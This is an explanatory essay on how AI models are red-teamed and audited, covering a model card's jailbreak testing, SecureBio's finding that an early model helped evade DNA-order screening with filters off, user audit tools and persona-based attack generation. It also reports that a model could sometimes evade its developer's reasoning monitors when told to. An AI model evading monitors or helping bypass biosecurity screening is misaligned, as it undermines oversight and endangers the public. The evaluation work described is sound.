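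The card is less clear about success against stated goals. In the jailbreak section, OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models but gives no pass mark, so readers can't tell whether it did well enough. The section also omits the cost of the tests and the hours of work and computing behind them. OpenAI had disclosed more about GPT-5.6, reporting that it used over 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work across many forbidden requests. The figure leaves out human work, but it gives outsiders some idea of what a comparable search would take.

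OpenAI gives a fuller account of repairs. After searching GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks, it improved its safeguards' coverage of those it found. It trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, checked it against old jailbreaks, and enabled it to refuse more requests from users flagged as high-risk. The card also covers many other evaluations, including difficult conversations based on real use, tests for users under 18, and a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI reports these separately from the attacks, so readers can tell which results came from an adversary.

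OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary published on the same day, is closer to a stamp of approval. It supports the statement that Astra is much harder to jailbreak by citing "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation", but doesn't list what the testers found. However, it links to the full card and includes some bad news. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to try. OpenAI would have had good reason to omit this if it only wanted to reassure readers.

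According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also disclosed that the model, released in November, had become less resistant to jailbreaks. The commentary says OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. Mowshowitz, often a critic of the company, praised the plain reporting but considered the problem only partly solved.

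The best recent example of a fault being found and fixed comes from SecureBio, an outside tester. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment that began on 26 October, about three weeks before the model's release. One benchmark tested whether the model would help evade the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI's separate biological filters blocked every request. With the filters off, however, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier models tested before release had refused them all. SecureBio considered this serious because a user might jailbreak the filters, or OpenAI might disable them for trusted customers. It told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request even without the filters.

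SecureBio published the fault, the repair and the retest 15 days after the model came out. It also reviewed its own work against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments and the kind of shared reporting rule that Feffer and colleagues had found missing. The perfect retest score came from the same benchmark that had exposed the fault, so it may not hold for other kinds of requests. Most of the assessment used fixed benchmarks of knowledge, skill and refusal rather than red-teaming, although SecureBio's virologists also questioned the model by hand.

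Some tests leave out the safeguards. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes switching off the models' cyber safeguards to see whether the models could break into a realistic company network on their own. This measures how much damage a model could do if its safeguards failed, whereas red-teaming the safeguards tests whether they fail. CSET found that people often use "red-teaming" for both, which makes it easy to cite results from one as evidence about the other.

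### Holding a model back, and letting outsiders in

Feffer and colleagues suspected that internal teams might never recommend withholding a model. For GPT-6 Astra, however, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that could block use even inside the company. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI also paused work that did not yet comply with its new safeguards. But the tests control internal use rather than public release. A model can also fail one without any adversary trying to trick it, so they support the case for internal evaluation in general more than the case for red-teaming.

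Outside testers can see things that customers can't. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. OpenAI also suggested ways to bring out the model's full abilities, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

This access partly makes up for the public's inability to see what companies do in private. It also eases the conflict of interest in internal testing, although OpenAI still decided whether to release the model. SecureBio gave OpenAI its final report four days before the release, but customers couldn't read SecureBio's or AISI's findings until about two weeks after the release.

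## Can better tools make audits by users and researchers work?

Ordinary users of an image generator don't have SecureBio's expertise or special access, and may not notice when a picture is unfair. The 2023 study of user audits showed that companies struggled to get useful reports from such users, so Deng and colleagues built WeAudit, a website that guides users through an audit step by step.

They began by watching 11 people try to audit Stable Diffusion through an ordinary interface. All 11 struggled to explain which part of a picture was harmful and why, even when they sensed a problem. One noticed that the "poor people" in a set of pictures all wore the same style of clothes, but couldn't put the problem into words.

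### One user's audit

In the main trial, a student labelled F17 looked at Stable Diffusion's pictures of "Pakistani people" and at first saw nothing wrong with them. WeAudit can show the results of two prompts side by side, and F17 could see the unfairness only by comparing these pictures with the ones for "Indian people", which were clearly of higher quality.

A user who finds something like this fills in a report with three main questions: what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like if the problem were fixed. F17 wrote that the difference was "unfair for people like me who come from Pakistan". A user's suggested fix often makes clear what bothered them, though developers may never adopt it.

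Users can also tick a box if their report concerns their own identity. One software engineer thought this would let a team give some reports more weight without collecting demographic data, which companies in the 2023 study had found hard to ask for.

The report then goes to a forum. Under another of F17's reports, which compared pictures of professors and teaching assistants, a student agreed that the model was probably biased and suggested balancing the number of men and women in its training data. Other commenters disagreed with a report and explained why, and several practitioners found these comments more useful than a split vote.

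Finally, strangers verify the report. They say whether its language is clear and whether they "understand why the reporter finds this AI behavior harmful". If not, they can say why, for example that they couldn't follow the reasoning or that the report doesn't match the pictures. Verifiers don't have to agree that the output is harmful, so someone with no connection to Pakistan could approve F17's report without sharing the complaint. That should protect minority views better than a vote on whether the pictures are harmful.

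### What the students found and missed

In the trial, 45 students at a US university each audited Stable Diffusion for 40 minutes and then had three weeks to discuss the results. They spent over four-fifths of their auditing time on the comparison page and submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different prompts. They also posted 62 comments. Seven of the nine most frequent commenters had submitted only one or two reports, so the forum gave people who disliked searching for harms another way to contribute.

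The trial had no control group auditing the same model without WeAudit, so the figures can't show how many of these harms the students would have found anyway. The figures do show that students used the comparison page heavily, and F17's account explains how it could help.

The students were also an unusual group of users. Deng and colleagues had a good reason for choosing them, which was to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an unfinished tool, but 31 of the 45 were Asian and only three were African American. The trial can't show how well WeAudit works for people who are older or less used to such software, although the oldest of the 11 people in the first study was 80.

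The reports concentrated on familiar subjects. Of the 205 tags naming an affected group, 76 were for race and 65 for gender, together more than two-thirds. WeAudit showed users which topics others had neglected, which led one user, F17, to look for harms to disabled people. Some gaps remained. For example, no report had tags for both disability and education.

WeAudit also offered 50 examples from earlier expert audits, which again raised the question of how much guidance to give. Students who looked at more examples submitted more reports for each prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77), but the reports were often close variations on the examples. One student saw an example about "professional hairstyles" and immediately afterwards reported on "professional head-shots". Examples probably help a company get more reports, but they may not help it find a harm that no expert has thought of.

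The researchers recruited 84 crowdworkers to verify the reports. On average, about 80% of a report's verifiers said they understood why its author found the output harmful. Verifiers could understand a report without agreeing with it, so this figure doesn't show how many reports were correct. Low scores came mostly from unclear writing, but in a few cases every member of the research team understood the harm and most verifiers did not.

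Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from members of groups with few verifiers, since 55 verifiers identified as White and 11 as Asian. If so, the verifiers could still vote down auditor 39's report, even on the less demanding question of whether the complaint makes sense. A company could reduce this risk by reading every report whose auditor ticked the identity box, however the verifiers voted.

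The researchers then showed the results to ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI. All ten found that the reports helped them understand the harms and what to do about them, and several wanted the comparison page for their internal testing. But the reports were about someone else's model, so the interviews can't show whether the practitioners would have fixed anything.

Their comments on priorities are less encouraging. Several said they would look for reports that had surprised other users, and one explained that surprise predicts what people will react to on Twitter. Deng and colleagues object that this puts the company's reputation ahead of the people harmed. A company could put off F17's complaint about picture quality, even if it is correct, because few people would share it. WeAudit makes a complaint easier to understand, but the company still decides whether to act on it.

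Payment is another unsolved problem. Students tried about five sets of prompts for every report they submitted. Paying by the report would encourage people to look for quick, repetitive finds, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022. One practitioner worried that paying for time instead would reward people who only pretended to explore.

### Sharing the work with AI agents

In September 2026, Park and colleagues, including Deng, described a system called Human-Agent Audit Collaboration, which builds on WeAudit by giving some of the work to AI agents. Over four months, they held 15 meetings with three practitioners to decide which tasks the agents should do.

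| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Thinking of test prompts | An agent suggests three, and the auditor can use, edit or ignore them |
| Reading replies and deciding what to try next | The auditor |
| Spotting failures | An agent called the Detector flags them, and the auditor confirms or dismisses each one |
| Writing the report | An agent drafts it, and the auditor edits and submits it |
| Grouping reports from many audits | An agent |
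| Deciding which findings matter | Practitioners at the company |

They tried the first four steps with 71 students from one university course, most of whom had never done any red-teaming. Students tried to get bad advice out of a simulated shopping assistant by, for example, building false assumptions into a question or claiming professional expertise. Each student worked for 12 minutes with the agents and 12 minutes without them, and about half started with each version, so practice alone shouldn't favour either one.

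The mean attack success rate rose from 4.0% without the agents to 14.2% with them. Thirty students did better with the agents, six did worse, and the other 35 had no success with or without them. With the agents, students also sent more prompts (310 compared with 248) and tried more kinds of attack (an average of 3.3 compared with 2.5), but the number of different failures they looked for hardly changed.

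The suggested prompts helped people who didn't know where to begin. Some students found that the suggestions also narrowed their thinking, and one began writing prompts in the agent's style. Twenty-one ignored the suggestions, and 33 used only the suggested prompts.

### Why 275 flags became 51 successes

The Detector flagged possible failures in 275 of the 310 turns (a prompt and its reply) in the assisted sessions, but only 51 turns counted as successful attacks. Park and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the student had concluded that it succeeded. They used another AI model, GPT-5.2, to infer this from the student's written reflection or final report.

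The Detector's flags and a student's judgment can differ for good reasons. The Detector looked for eight types of failure, including overconfidence, and flagged even those it rated as low risk. For example, if the assistant refuses to recommend a dangerous product but makes an unsupported claim about a safer one, the Detector could flag the claim while the student writes that the assistant handled the request well. Some students also complained that the Detector raised false alarms.

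That can't fully explain the gap, though. Students chose the same failure category as the Detector on 264 of the 275 flagged turns, and they rated 133 turns as high or critical in severity. At least 82 of those 133 did not count as successes. The paper doesn't reconcile these figures. Students may have accepted the Detector's ratings without much thought, or GPT-5.2 may have misread some of their conclusions.

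The written conclusions were not always the students' own work either. Students submitted 150 of the 160 agent-drafted reports unchanged. The drafting agent had already received the Detector's verdict, so when GPT-5.2 read a report, it could record that verdict, reworded by the agent, as the student's judgment. Some drafts were no doubt accurate, and students had little reason to polish them when they had 12 minutes to find as many failures as possible. But one student admitted that with AI help "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

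It is therefore unclear how much of the rise from 4.0% to 14.2% came from better attacks. Prompts that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in assisted sessions and 4.4% in unassisted ones. The students may have learned from the agent's suggestions, or the Detector may have made them more willing to call a reply a failure. Park and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which involved AI help. Asking students for their own verdict before showing them the Detector's would also help.

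The researchers then interviewed four practitioners who work at or with the same e-commerce platform. The practitioners wanted to rerun a successful attack after a repair, the kind of follow-up that the 2024 red-teaming paper asked companies to report. This requires a record of the whole conversation and the version of each AI system involved. Otherwise, if failures fell, it would be unclear whether the shopping assistant had improved or someone had only changed the Detector.

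When an auditor and the Detector disagree, the practitioners' version of the system shows both judgments. This would help auditor number 39, because practitioners could see a dissenting view instead of only a total.

### Can AI stand in for missing users?

A company that can't find auditors from a particular group might try having an AI model imitate them. During an internship at Apple, Deng began testing a related method, in which a model rewrites test prompts from the point of view of an invented person. In *PersonaTeaming* (2025), Deng, Kim and colleagues reported that this raised attack success by up to 144.1% compared with an existing automated method. They tested only GPT-4o, which also wrote the prompts and judged the results.

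Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) found smaller gains in a fuller paper with the same short title, which tested six models. Invented red-teaming experts tailored to each prompt raised the average success rate from 15.3% to 22.3%. Two fixed characters meant to represent ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor, did slightly worse than using no character.

Eleven practitioners tried a version that let them write their own characters. They found its prompts useful for new ideas, but one thought most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group. In the 2023 study, the team that invented fictional users had a similar problem. Deng and colleagues accept that such characters can be stereotypes and don't replace people with relevant experience.

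### Asking researchers before there is a product

By the time there is a system to audit, the research behind it may be years old and the researchers may have moved on. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) studied the research stage in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*. They interviewed 25 researchers with experience at 12 technology companies, in fields from computer graphics to computational biology, and found four main obstacles.

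The first was distance from product teams. Many researchers believed their work affected society only through products, but they often didn't know whether or how a product team would use it. One said secrecy agreements between teams kept this information from them. Many concluded that preventing harm was the product team's job.

Company culture also discouraged people from raising problems. A junior researcher working on face-swapping software had thought about how people might misuse it, but kept quiet because "I don't want to be a buzz killer". Another said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had made colleagues afraid to speak. Fast product development made this worse, and one product team had already built a researcher's model into new features by the time the paper describing its limitations came out.

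The third obstacle was that all but two of the 25 confused the effects of their research on society with the ethics of carrying it out, such as protecting participants' privacy. These are separate concerns, because a project can treat its participants well and still produce a tool that harms other people. Even researchers who worked on responsible AI confused the two.

Finally, most had no regular process for thinking about harm. One team held several brainstorming sessions on the benefits of its work and wrote up the results, but discussed possible harms only in passing during meetings. Some conferences ask authors for a statement about the wider impact of their work, and 16 of the 25 said they began thinking about it only when the deadline was close.

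To help, Deng and colleagues designed a form called the Societal Impact Assessment template. They revised it through seven versions with the same 25 researchers and 16 people who had experience with impact assessments or responsible computing. They also wrote ten recommendations for organisations that want to design or adapt such a form.

The final version of the form has 16 questions in four parts. Researchers describe the project and what they plan to release, then its intended uses, then whom it could help or harm. They consider accidental misuse, deliberate abuse and harm from using the work as intended. In the last part they rank the risks and plan what to do about them. If they can't fix a problem, they must say how they will encourage someone else to, which makes it harder to leave everything to the product team. An introductory video explains that the form isn't about protecting research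 participants.

Fifteen research interns at a large US technology company tried the form for a week on their current projects. They spent an average of 81 minutes on it, and 11 went back to it at least once. Fourteen thought it could help them write an impact statement, and 11 said it added value to their research. One intern was developing technology for blind people and had assumed that it could do no harm. After filling in the form, this intern saw unintended consequences and planned to change the design.

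That planned change is the most concrete result. The other results are the interns' comments on the form, and the study had no comparison group. The researchers did not analyse the completed forms, because that would have revealed unpublished projects. They had wanted to test the form on full-time researchers, but some feared that rivals would learn of their ideas, and others were reluctant to spend the time. This suggests that the people the form was meant for may not fill it in voluntarily.

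A company could require it and have managers read the answers. One of the experts had seen the quality of assessments improve dramatically once researchers learned that managers and executives would read them. But junior researchers were already reluctant to mention harms to their managers, so the policy might make their answers more thorough but less frank.
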